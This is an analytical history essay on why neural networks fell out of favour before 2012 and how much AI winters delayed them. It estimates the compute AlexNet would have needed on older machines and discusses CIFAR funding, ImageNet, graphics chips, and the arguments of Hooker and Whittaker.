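The best-known explanation of why backpropagation fell out of favour again in the 1990s comes from Geoffrey Hinton. In a lecture, Hinton (2012), *The ups and downs of back propagation*, blames computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small. Labelled data are examples that come with the right answer. He adds that researchers started their networks with badly chosen weights, usually too small. Course slides from the University of Waterloo give another version of his list, with four items:

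- The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
- The computers were millions of times too slow.
- Researchers set the starting weights "in a stupid way".
- They used the wrong non-linearity, the curve that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output.

The two versions differ by a factor of ten on data and a thousand on computers, so Hinton's numbers are rough impressions. Besides data and computing power, the list includes two missing ideas, better starting weights and a better unit, that a larger field might have found sooner.

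Both of those ideas address the same problem. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at every layer by the sigmoid's slope, which is never more than 0.25. With weights of about 1, less than a thousandth of the signal along any one path remains after five layers, so the early layers hardly learn. Smaller weights make this worse. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, avoids the problem because it outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever the sum is positive.

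Hinton kept working on neural networks when they had little support, so he has an interest in believing that the method was sound all along. But he also describes a bet from 1995 that shows how little anyone knew at the time. Vladimir Vapnik was the leading advocate of support vector machines, a rival method that learns a single layer of weights and has a much stronger theory behind it. He bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big networks trained with backpropagation. Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why such networks worked well on large data sets. Both were wrong, and Hinton concludes that the obstacle had been practical, which can be tested with arithmetic.

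### AlexNet on older machines

AlexNet is the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses at each photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their original paper) reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture. It has 60 million weights, and training took about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs.

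One run of AlexNet on one photograph takes about 720 million multiplications and as many additions, calculated from the sizes of its layers. Training takes about three times as many operations per photograph, or about 4.35 billion, because the program must also pass the errors back and work out the change to each weight.

*1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 4.35 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP*

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the computation from the hardware instead. It multiplies the number of graphics chips (two) by each chip's top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, the training time of five and a half days, and an assumed 33% utilisation. The result is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which agrees well with the other method.

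Older machines would have needed the following times for the same work. The last column assumes that they too ran at a third of their top speed.

| Machine | Top speed per second | Time at top speed | Time at a third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 7600, 1969 | 36 million | 410 years | 1,240 years |
| Cray-1A, late 1970s | 160 million | 93 years | 280 years |
| Supercomputer of 1990 | 1 billion | 15 years | 45 years |
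| Fastest machine of June 1993 | 60 billion | 3 months | 9 months |
| Supercomputer of about 1997 | 1 trillion | 5 days | 16 days |

The first speed comes from the label on the original CDC 7600, reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *7600 supercomputer section*, and the second comes from the MIMMS Museum. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the round figures for 1990 and the late 1990s. The 1993 speed is the leading result in the first TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. It was measured on a standard test, so assuming only a third of it may be too pessimistic. The times for the oldest machines may be too optimistic, since OpenAI assumes only 17% utilisation for ordinary processors, and that rate would nearly double the times.

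The first CDC 7600 cost $5.1 million and ran from January 1969 to October 1988. If it had spent all that time training AlexNet at a third of its top speed, it would have completed one of the 90 passes through the training data and part of the second.

Memory was also far too small. At four bytes each, AlexNet's weights alone take up 240 megabytes, sixty times what the 7600 had. The training photographs, stored uncompressed at 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, take up about 236 gigabytes. By Moravec's figures, a supercomputer of 1990 had about one gigabyte of memory, so it would have had to read the photographs from tape or disk repeatedly. No machine could have held them all in memory until the late 1990s.

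Money would not have solved this in 1969. Training AlexNet within twenty years would have taken 62 machines at a total price of $316 million, not counting power, repairs and wages. That would have paid for only one network, with an error rate of 18.2%. To reach 15.3%, Krizhevsky and his colleagues averaged seven networks, two of which they had first trained on a collection of 15 million photographs. The price also leaves out the many experiments they ran to find a design that worked.

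From about 1993, a government laboratory had enough computing power to train AlexNet, but it had neither the design nor the photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that labelled image sets held only tens of thousands of pictures until shortly before their work, and they call the ImageNet collection, first described in 2009, "the essential missing ingredient".

### Digits and backgammon in 1970

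Smaller tasks needed far less computation. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a convolutional network to read digits from handwritten zip codes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the network in 2022, counts 9,760 weights and about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per digit. Training went through 7,291 digits 23 times, which took about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much.

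At a third of its top speed, the CDC 7600 could have done this in an hour and a half. Programs often run much more slowly than such estimates suggest. LeCun's took three days on a Sun workstation, or only about 250,000 FLOP per second. But even if the 7600 had been ten times slower than assumed, it would have finished in about 15 hours. The images, only 16 pixels square, would have taken up less than half of its memory. Americans had been writing zip codes on envelopes since 1963, and a few people could have labelled 7,291 digits in a day or two.

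A convolutional network saves compute by processing a small window of its input at a time. According to Communications of the ACM, this design greatly reduced the number of connections and let such networks succeed on weak computers. Fukushima's neocognitron had a similar layout in 1980.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in the early 1990s, is another example. It learned backgammon without labelled data, by playing against itself until it could compete with very strong human players. Training took about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, which the 7600 could have completed in nearly three weeks. The program's weights, fewer than 20,000, would have fitted in the 7600's fast memory.

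That would have been possible in 1970, but expensive. The 7600 cost about $140,000 per million operations per second at top speed. The computers that AI laboratories used cost more for the same speed. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1970s a machine that ran a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) cost about a million dollars. If a 7600 lasted five years, three weeks of its time would have cost about $54,000. That is slightly more than the Office of Naval Research had available for Rosenblatt, by Denicoff's account, and well within what ARPA could spend. A laboratory with an ordinary 1-MIPS machine would have needed to run it for nearly eight months. Tesauro also needed many attempts to get the program right, which would have added to the time and cost.

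The idea of learning a game from experience was not new either. Moravec notes that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM 704 in 1958, adjusted its own scoring of positions and beat a Connecticut champion. But programmers in 1970 lacked a way to train hidden units.

A lack of ideas, then, prevented earlier demonstrations with digits and backgammon, but slow computers would still have limited practical use. Reading one digit takes about 128,000 operations, so a 1-MIPS computer could have read about three five-digit zip codes every two seconds. A post office of 1970 would have paid a million dollars for a machine that sorted letters about as fast as a clerk. Moravec observes that good programs for reading printed text appeared when widely available computers reached 10 MIPS, around the end of the 1980s, and that programs able to learn unusual typefaces followed once those computers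 passed 100 MIPS. An early digit reader might have kept neural networks in favour with funders, but it would have taken years to pay for itself.

### Experiments that separate ideas from inputs

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tried the old method on new hardware. They trained their networks on a graphics chip, a processor built for drawing images that performs many small calculations at once. Each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, without convolution. The method was plain backpropagation with random starting weights and an S-shaped unit that LeCun had described by 1998. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

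"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) reports a network that misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records, 0.39% and 0.40%, came from more complicated methods. Error fell from 0.49% to 0.35% as the networks grew from 1.3 million to 12.1 million weights, though one with nine hidden layers and 8.9 million weights had an error rate of 0.44%. The best network trained for 114.5 hours on a graphics chip that ran backpropagation 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months.

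This is the best experimental evidence for the delay reading, and Cireşan and his colleagues conclude that advances in hardware may matter more than advances in algorithms. But they also relied on the idea of rotating, stretching and wobbling every training image before each pass, so that the network rarely saw the same picture twice. The wobbling method dates from 2003. They report no run without it, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from computing power alone. The gain was also modest, because a network with one hidden layer of 800 units had already reached 0.70% error in 2003.

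Their figures also suggest that researchers could have done part of this earlier. Networks of this kind got below 1% error in under two hours on the graphics chip. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors in the late 1990s ran at no more than a twentieth of the speed of 2010 processors. Allowing for that and for the graphics chip's advantage over an ordinary processor, two hours becomes about 1,600 hours, or ten weeks, on one late-1990s computer. The record-breaking run would have taken about ten years. Someone patient could have shown in the late 1990s that deep, plain networks worked fairly well, but Cireşan and colleagues found no published attempt to train really big ones on MNIST. One reason they give is that deep networks at first seemed no better than shallow ones.

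In an experiment, Karpathy kept LeCun's small 1989 network and added later ideas one at a time. The original digit images are lost, so he used the same number of images from MNIST instead. LeCun's network had misread 5.0% of its original test digits.

| Version of the network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 4.09% |
| + a modern output layer and measure of error | 4.38% |
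| + a modern rule for adjusting weights | 3.59% |
| + training images shifted by up to one pixel, with more passes | 2.19% |
| + ReLUs and dropout, with more passes | 1.59% |
| 1989 copy with seven times the data and more passes, none of the changes above | 2.74% |
| All the changes and seven times the data | 1.25% |

Dropout randomly switches off units during training so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Together the ideas removed about 60% of the mistakes, while extra data alone removed a third. Each result comes from a single run on 2,007 test digits. The first two rows differ by only five digits, which is too few to be meaningful, but the larger differences are probably real. The biggest single gain came from shifting the images, which in effect supplies more data.

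LeCun could have trained the improved version on his own workstation in about 12 days, compared with three for the original. Karpathy's result is evidence that only a lack of ideas kept the 1989 digit reader from reaching an error of about 1.6%. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements and judged that he could not have gone much further without a bigger computer.

However, Karpathy knew which ideas to try because other people had tested them on far faster machines. When ReLUs were the only change he made to the 1989 network, they made no substantial difference, so a researcher who tried them in 1989 would have had good reason to drop them. In one of the AlexNet team's tests, a larger network learned six times faster with ReLUs than with S-shaped units, and the team writes that it could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs. Some of the ideas on Hinton's list were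 probably missing because nobody could yet run the networks in which they mattered.

Ideas and compute can partly replace each other. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute than in 2012. With the methods of 2019, the supercomputer of 1990 could have reached that accuracy in about a year instead of 45. By Cireşan's estimate, the computing power that a euro buys grows 100-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 44-fold gain from better hardware alone would take between five and a half and eight years.

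### The computers AI researchers could use

The view that AI winters delayed AI rather than derailed it assumes that computing power grew whether or not AI was in fashion. This is roughly true of the world's computers, but less true of the ones AI researchers could use. Moravec argues that the power available to a typical AI program barely rose above 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful.

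His explanation is that AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines. Around 1960 the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. As support weakened, they made do with medium-sized machines costing a few million dollars, and spent almost all of the 1970s on the PDP-10, which provided just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s many groups bought a VAX for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade individual researchers had $10,000 workstations, both still running at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 prices could hardly fall further and speed rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994, 500 by 1998 and, according to his web page *AI's Sudden Boil*, 1,000 by 2000.

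If Moravec is right, the first winter's funding cuts did limit computing power where it mattered. The field's growth also limited it, because the same money had to equip many more people. He also blames the belief, which he attributes to John McCarthy among others, that AI did not need faster machines.

Chess was the exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily through both winters until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that this progress shows faster machines would have helped the rest of AI. He points out that many AI researchers avoided chess and image analysis precisely because they thought speed was the limit there, and chose problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec replied that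 those researchers had misjudged how much computing power intelligence requires, which restates the point in dispute. The later success of neural networks supports Moravec on language and common sense, though the networks also needed enormous amounts of data.

Hanson also asked whether AI would have advanced faster if a few researchers had been given supercomputers and everybody else had been dismissed. Moravec calculated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have multiplied their computing power a hundredfold, an advantage of about seven years. He thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. He also doubted that a handful of people could do enough trial and error, since many discoveries depend on luck, which requires "having enough lottery tickets".

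The supercomputers of the time were not easy to use either. The company Thinking Machines designed its Connection Machine, an array of thousands of small processors, partly for neural networks. In an oral history on Web of Stories, someone who worked on it recalls that it was still "thousands of times too slow". Moravec spent part of 1992 at the company trying to run his robot program on a model with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, which two desktop workstations could have matched. Its successor, the CM-5, would have suited him better, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars, too much for any AI project he knew of. A large CM-5 was the fastest machine of June 1993 in the table above.

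The growth in training compute after AlexNet suggests that much of the world's computing power had been going unused for AI. OpenAI found that training compute increased 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. From 2012 to 2022, the compute used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, whereas before about 2010 each doubling took closer to two years.

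Better chips explain only a small part of this growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues compare AlexNet with NASNet-A, an image recognition network from 2018 that made half as many errors and used over 1,000 times as much compute. Better hardware accounted for only a factor of six. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which anyone could have paid for in 2012. There was therefore room to use much more compute on existing hardware, and companies used up that room once they had a reason to. In the 2000s hardly anyone had a reason. LeCun writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software have "greatly influenced" progress in neural networks. He is right to include software, because before 2007 programmers who wanted to use a graphics chip had to disguise their calculations as drawing operations.

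### Did mathematical limits bind as well?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, offer a different explanation of why the leading methods failed. They describe three constraints:

- *Representation.* The method can't express the answer, as with a single threshold unit and exclusive-or.
- *Computation.* Finding the answer takes too long, either in the worst case or in practice.
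- *Statistics.* The data are too few for theory to guarantee that what a program has learned will hold for new examples.

A method is in a "winter regime" if at least two of these constraints limit it at once, given realistic amounts of data and compute. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that the methods were vulnerable for mathematical reasons, whatever funders did. They prove no new theorems and do not claim that the existing theorems caused the winters.

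The idea of joint constraints helps to explain why backpropagation disappointed people in the 1990s even though it removed the obstacle that had stopped Widrow and Rosenblatt. Researchers could now train hidden units, but they still lacked enough data and computing power. When a field eases one constraint at a time, it may see little benefit, and funders may reasonably conclude that nothing is working.

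However, the definition is too broad to serve as a test for winters. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a theorem that training a network with just two hidden threshold units is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. AlexNet had 50 weights for every training photograph, and classical theory guarantees nothing at that ratio. Read literally, the definition therefore puts AlexNet in a winter regime on two counts, at the start of the biggest boom AI has had. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar accept that a worst-case result doesn't make ordinary cases hard, and later in the paper they tie their condition to explicit budgets of data and compute. But if those budgets determine whether a constraint matters, the explanation is again compute and data.

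### How many years did neglect cost?

The lowest estimate of the delay in recognising photographs assumes that computing power and data would still have arrived when they did. Graphics chips became much easier to program in 2007, and the ImageNet collection appeared in 2009. AlexNet followed in 2012, so neglect can have delayed it by at most about three years, and any team would have needed some of that time to build the network. Prejudice against neural networks certainly remained. Krizhevsky and his colleagues recall that at about this time the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network could offer no insight into how to design a vision system.

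A larger and more confident field would also have obtained compute and data sooner. AlexNet used more compute than it needed to win. Thompson and his colleagues found that, in practice, the compute needed to reduce errors grows with the ninth power of the improvement. By that rule, a single network with 27 times less compute than AlexNet would have matched the runner-up's error rate of 26.2%. At Cireşan's rate of hardware progress, that smaller amount of compute would have cost as much between 2005 and 2007 as AlexNet's did in 2012. The rule comes from networks built since 2012, so applying it to smaller ones is risky, but Moravec's figures give a similar date. If desktop computers had kept doubling in speed every year after 1998, one that could train AlexNet in three months would have arrived between 2005 and 2007.

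It is harder to say when enough labelled photographs could have been available. Labelling them took money and patience more than new science, so researchers who badly wanted a million labelled pictures might have had them soon after the web filled with photographs, perhaps by 2002. Supercomputers were fast enough by then, so the delay would be about ten years. An even earlier date would have required a weapons laboratory to lend its best computer for work on a method that most experts had dismissed.

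A reasonable estimate of the loss is therefore three to ten years, with about five the most likely. This is a judgement. The loss might be close to zero if researchers could find the right design only by running hundreds of quick experiments, as the ReLU example suggests, or as much as fifteen years if an early digit reader would have kept money and students in the field from the 1970s on.

Neglect probably delayed the smaller results more. Computers could have trained the digit reader and TD-Gammon about twenty years before anyone did. Researchers would have needed some of that time to find backpropagation anyway, so neglect perhaps accounts for five to fifteen years of the delay.

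*Perceptrons* was published 43 years before AlexNet. For roughly the first 24 of those years, no computer could have trained AlexNet in less than a year.

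## Where the computing power and data came from

Before 2012, AI research paid for almost none of the computing power that revived neural networks, and for only part of the data. Armed forces, businesses and video game players paid for the chips, and the public put the photographs on the web. This matters because people who argue that AI winters only delayed AI assume that computing power and data would have grown whether or not AI was in fashion. But someone also had to combine chips, photographs and neural networks, and very few people were trying to do that from the mid-1990s to 2012.

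### The second decline of neural networks

Neural networks lost ground in the 1990s above all to the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik championed. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This is a convex problem, which means that a program can reach the best answer by making small improvements until none are left. A network with hidden layers has many local minima, where no small change helps even though a better answer may exist elsewhere. These had at first put Hinton off backpropagation. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who kept working on neural networks throughout, recalls in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that many researchers thought this obstacle insurmountable.

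The objection that neural networks would get stuck in poor local minima during training was largely wrong. Bengio wrote in 2016 that in a large enough network, most local minima are almost as good as the best one. This would have been hard to discover in 1995, when hardly anyone could train a network of the necessary size, so slow computers helped the objection survive. Researchers also had a practical reason to switch to other methods, since neural networks did not consistently beat them, as the historian Hsu (2025) points out in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

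By 2008 neural networks had nearly vanished from teaching. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes an AI course at Princeton that autumn that left its writer thinking they were a backwater. In an interview excerpted in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, Bengio says he "had to twist [his] students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared that journals and conferences would reject their papers. Quite often the papers were rejected, and some reviewers simply replied that the field no longer did neural nets.

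Like most of the evidence for this period, these are the memories of someone who turned out to be right. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, surveyed more than 40 historical works on machine learning and warn that practitioners' own histories tend to be biased towards events they took part in. Reviewers who rejected the papers have had less reason to write memoirs. It is therefore easier to establish that neural networks were unpopular than to judge how many of the rejections were unfair.

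### The Canadian programme

The best-known support for neural networks in these years came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that gets much of its money from governments. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 and joined CIFAR that year as a fellow of its first programme, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The programme began in 1983, during the boom in expert systems, according to an evaluation by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. AI funding from the boom years therefore helped bring Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, to Canada.

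In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded the institute to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it until 2013. Its members, who joined by invitation, included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng of Stanford, neuroscientists and physicists.

The programme was small. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (WIRED, 2014) puts the institute's contribution at half a million dollars a year, and another estimate is about twice that. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of DARPA's annual spending on its neural network programme at the end of the 1980s. The institute as a whole later spent about $21 million a year on its core activities, according to ISED.

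The money brought the three leading members together regularly. In the University of Toronto's *AM Turing Award given to Hinton*, Hinton said the group used to discuss unpublished ideas at small meetings before an annual conference in Vancouver. From 2005 the programme also ran a summer school, whose first class had 28 students. Half a million dollars could support a lot of activity because universities were already paying the professors. Hinton also had grants from Canada's science research council, and he spent 1998 to 2001 setting up a neuroscience unit in London. Accounts that credit one small grant with rescuing neural networks leave out these larger sources of support, which would have continued without it.

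### Did the revival depend on a few people?

Participants in the Canadian programme did much of the work that made companies pay attention. Hemmadi (2023) recounts in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today's AI boom* that in the summer of 2009, Hinton's students built a network that predicted phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from recordings. It worked better than anything companies had produced in three decades. Ng started a deep learning project at Google in 2011, and Hinton's laboratory produced AlexNet in 2012.

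Members of the programme nevertheless told WIRED that the deep learning revolution was inevitable, and that their work had only made some of it come sooner. Their account fits the view that AI winters delayed AI rather than derailed it, although they could have claimed more credit by saying the opposite. Their opinion is not decisive, since successful people often see their success as inevitable in hindsight, but some of the technical history supports them.

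The programme's most celebrated early advance was a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which Hinton's and Bengio's groups published in 2006. Each layer first learned to represent its input without labels, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network from those starting weights. But Dan Cireşan and his colleagues set their 2010 record on handwritten digits without the layer-by-layer stage, and AlexNet did not use it either. The method's main lasting contribution was probably to convince people that deep networks were worth trying again.

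Cireşan worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, which was not part of the Canadian programme. Schmidhuber had also kept working through the decline. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network design that can retain information over long sequences. In 2011 the laboratory's DanNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics chips, won four image recognition contests. AlexNet used the same combination a year later. Hsu writes that DanNet's victories did not change the field because they were on smaller data sets.

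Schmidhuber has complained for years about how the credit was shared. His *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* accuses LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, whom he describes as CIFAR-funded collaborators, of citing one another heavily while leaving out the field's pioneers. Both sides have reputations to protect, and CIFAR has an obvious interest in being credited with foresight. The contest results do not depend on anyone's memory, however, and they show that a second group had a very similar method working before AlexNet.

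Without the Canadian programme, the Swiss group would still have built DanNet in 2011, and the ImageNet contest was open to anyone. A delay of one to three years seems a fair guess. Without either group, the delay could have been considerably longer, because few other people had recent experience of training large networks.

Speech recognition offers less evidence of independent work. Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley had used neural networks for speech since the late 1980s, but its systems never displaced the standard statistical ones. The breakthrough of 2009 came from Toronto. According to Neuron Makers' *Breakthrough*, two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, took the work to a workshop in Whistler, British Columbia, that December.

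The next events are better evidence that the winters delayed AI rather than derailed it. Hinton and a third student, Navdeep Jaitly, offered the method to Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, which turned it down. Jaitly went to Google instead, and Google built the technology into its Android phones. Microsoft and IBM had each taken one of Hinton's other students as an intern. David Friedman's argument that a useful technology needs acceptance only somewhere holds well here, since the refusal affected only Research in Motion.

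### Who paid for the chips

Military demand gave the chip industry its start. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought almost all the integrated circuits that American firms made. The average price of a circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to under $3 in 1968. By then, most circuits went to other customers. After that, businesses, and later people buying home computers and phones, paid for most of the improvement in chips.

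Graphics chips have a similar history. Around 1980, Jim Clark developed the Geometry Engine at Stanford, a chip that calculated how solid objects look on a screen. DARPA paid for it through its chip-design programme, which was separate from its AI grants. Clark founded Silicon Graphics to sell machines based on the chip, and some of the company's engineers later left to start 3dfx, an early maker of graphics cards for video games. From the late 1990s, most of the money for each faster generation of graphics chips came from game players.

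Drawing a scene on a screen and running a neural network happen to need the same sort of arithmetic. The colour of one point on the screen usually doesn't depend on the colour of the next, so thousands of simple processors can calculate them all at once. The units in a layer of a neural network can also add up their inputs at the same time. A few researchers had noticed this by 2004, and their work became much easier in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips directly. Nvidia wanted to sell chips for uses beyond graphics, of which neural networks were a very minor one.

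CUDA was one company's decision, but it does not seem to have been essential. Nvidia's main rival, ATI, released its own tool at about the same time, and by 2009 programmers could use a shared standard, OpenCL, for several firms' chips. Customers in science and engineering wanted cheap parallel arithmetic regardless of what happened to AI.

AI researchers could hardly have paid to develop chips like these themselves. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million, which is equal to 60 to 160 years of funding for the Canadian programme at half a million dollars a year.

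AI budgets paid for some hardware in the 1980s, but most of it had no lasting influence. The market for computers built to run LISP disappeared along with the market for expert systems. Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended. Because DARPA turned from AI to numerical computing, the second winter may even have slightly increased spending on the kind of computing that neural networks later needed.

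### Photographs, labels and Fei-Fei Li

The photographs also came from outside AI research. People had posted them on the web for their own reasons, and search engines had made them easy to find. But AI researchers still had to turn them into training data.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, began planning ImageNet in 2006. According to Hsu, she wanted pictures for every noun in English, which went against the conventional wisdom of her field. Understanding AI reports that one mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far". The nouns came from WordNet, a database of words and their relationships that psychologists at Princeton had started in the 1980s. Li and her students collected candidate pictures from the internet, then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check whether each picture matched its noun.

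A rough calculation shows how much depended on determination. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million photographs. Suppose that three people spent two seconds each checking every candidate picture, and that nine out of ten candidates were wrong. Workers would have needed 20,000 hours to check the 12 million candidates. That is ten years' work for one person, or $200,000 at $10 an hour. These assumptions are invented, and the full collection was more than ten times larger, but almost any large funder could have afforded the labour a few years earlier if someone had made a convincing case for it.

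A data set on the scale of ImageNet would probably have appeared within a few years without Li, because others were heading in the same direction. In 2008 Antonio Torralba and two colleagues at MIT published a collection of 80 million tiny pictures from the web, found by searching for WordNet's nouns. Nobody had checked most of the labels, so it was a poor substitute for ImageNet, but people could have been paid to check them. Alex Krizhevsky first practised on CIFAR-10, a hand-checked selection of 60,000 of these pictures named after the Canadian institute.

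Hsu describes data and graphics chips as two developments from outside AI. This is true of the photographs and the chips but not of the labels, because Li worked in AI and wanted to improve computer vision. But she did not design ImageNet for neural networks, and other methods won the first two years of the contest, 2010 and 2011, with only small improvements. The data that revived neural networks therefore did not depend on money for neural networks, though it did depend on a field of computer vision that paid its researchers and gave them students.

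### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google, calls this kind of luck the hardware lottery. An idea wins it when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her oldest example is the computer Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but could never build, partly because he had trouble getting parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main principles a century later, once electronics could carry them out.

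Neural networks are Hooker's most important case. Most of the ideas behind deep learning existed by 1989, and she blames unsuitable hardware for most of the wait that followed. An ordinary processor is good at long chains of varied instructions, but its connection to memory is narrow, and a large network must constantly fetch weights from memory. Hooker calls the arrival of graphics chips a "hardware fluke". Software also held neural networks back. LISP and Prolog suited symbolic AI very well but neural networks badly, and good software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

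Her account explains a good deal, but she overstates her case when she writes that training deep networks on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible". LeCun trained a network with several layers on a workstation in 1989. Her best example of the advantage of graphics chips also shows that ordinary processors could train such networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to pick out cats, and a year later another team did the same with four graphics chips and two cores. If each of Google's cores performed half a billion useful operations per second, a cluster that size could have trained AlexNet in about 16 hours.

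Without video games, deep learning would probably still have arrived, perhaps a few years later and almost certainly in a different place. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. A revival that needed 16,000 cores would have had to start inside a large company or a government laboratory.

Hooker writes that hardware lotteries can "delay research progress by casting successful ideas as failures", and she treats the decades before 2012 as an example. She doesn't claim that the outcome itself was a matter of luck. Supporters of the delay reading can accept almost all of this. The fluke was that game players, who did not care what AI researchers thought of neural networks, paid for the chips.

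Hooker's argument gives reason to doubt that the best method won. Some other approach may have failed only because no mass market ever paid for the hardware it needed. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that runs badly on chips specialised for today's networks. Its developers hoped it would cope better with rotated objects. She admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. An idea that failed for lack of suitable machines is hard to distinguish from a bad idea, so nobody can say how many have failed for that reason.

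### Whittaker's argument about concentrated resources

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, gives a more political explanation. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that the celebrated advances of the previous decade were "not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs in AI techniques" but came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few large technology companies. She takes AlexNet's success in 2012 as an early example, according to Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research*. She compares the companies' influence over research with that of the US military during the Cold War.

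Whittaker also connects this concentration with advertising. Companies that earned money from targeted advertising had to collect records of what people did, and needed large data centres to process them. In a conversation published as AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, she ties the rise of AI to that business model and to the privatisation of the internet. In a speech reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she said that data and compute still determine who wins.

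AlexNet fits this argument badly. A graduate student trained it on hardware that a keen gamer might own, using photographs that university researchers had collected and released. No large technology company supplied the data or the computing power, although Amazon ran the website where workers checked the labels. The claim that nothing new had happened in AI techniques is also too strong, as Andrej Karpathy's improvements to the 1989 digit reader show.

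Whittaker's account of what came next is better supported. Google bought the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had formed, and within a few years the leading systems needed far more computing power than any university could afford. This concentration of resources helps explain why companies took charge of neural networks so quickly and why they put them to the uses they did, though it doesn't explain why neural networks came back. If commercial data collection had been strictly limited, the 2012 breakthrough might still have happened, but the AI industry might have been quite different by 2020.

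Whittaker's explanation is also closer to the delay reading than its politics suggest. In a thread quoted in the blog post *the NYT AI explainer misses the point*, she says that data and compute made old AI techniques do new things. Ray Kurzweil believes this too, but they disagree about where the data and compute came from. Kurzweil treats the growth of computing as something close to a law of nature, while Whittaker treats it as the result of business decisions that governments permitted. The post notes that graphics chips were developed for unrelated purposes, and a supporter of the delay reading could make the same point about advertising. Google built its data centres to run a search engine and sell advertisements, and would have built them even if every AI laboratory had closed in 1995.

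### AI budgets and social choice

Hooker and Whittaker both show that society built the inputs to deep learning. Most of those inputs depended on social choices, but not on AI budgets.

| Input before 2012 | Likely effect of removing all AI budgets | What could have withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, faster chips | Very little | Governments, firms and consumers in many countries buying far less electronics |
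| Programmable graphics chips | Very little | Several competing companies all keeping their chips closed |
| Photographs on the web | None | Courts or legislatures forbidding researchers to copy them in bulk |
| Checked labels | Years of delay, since computer vision researchers organised the work | A few funders and universities refusing to support it |
| People who could train large networks | Severe, though physicists and neuroscientists might have kept some of the skills | Universities and a handful of funders giving up on the subject |

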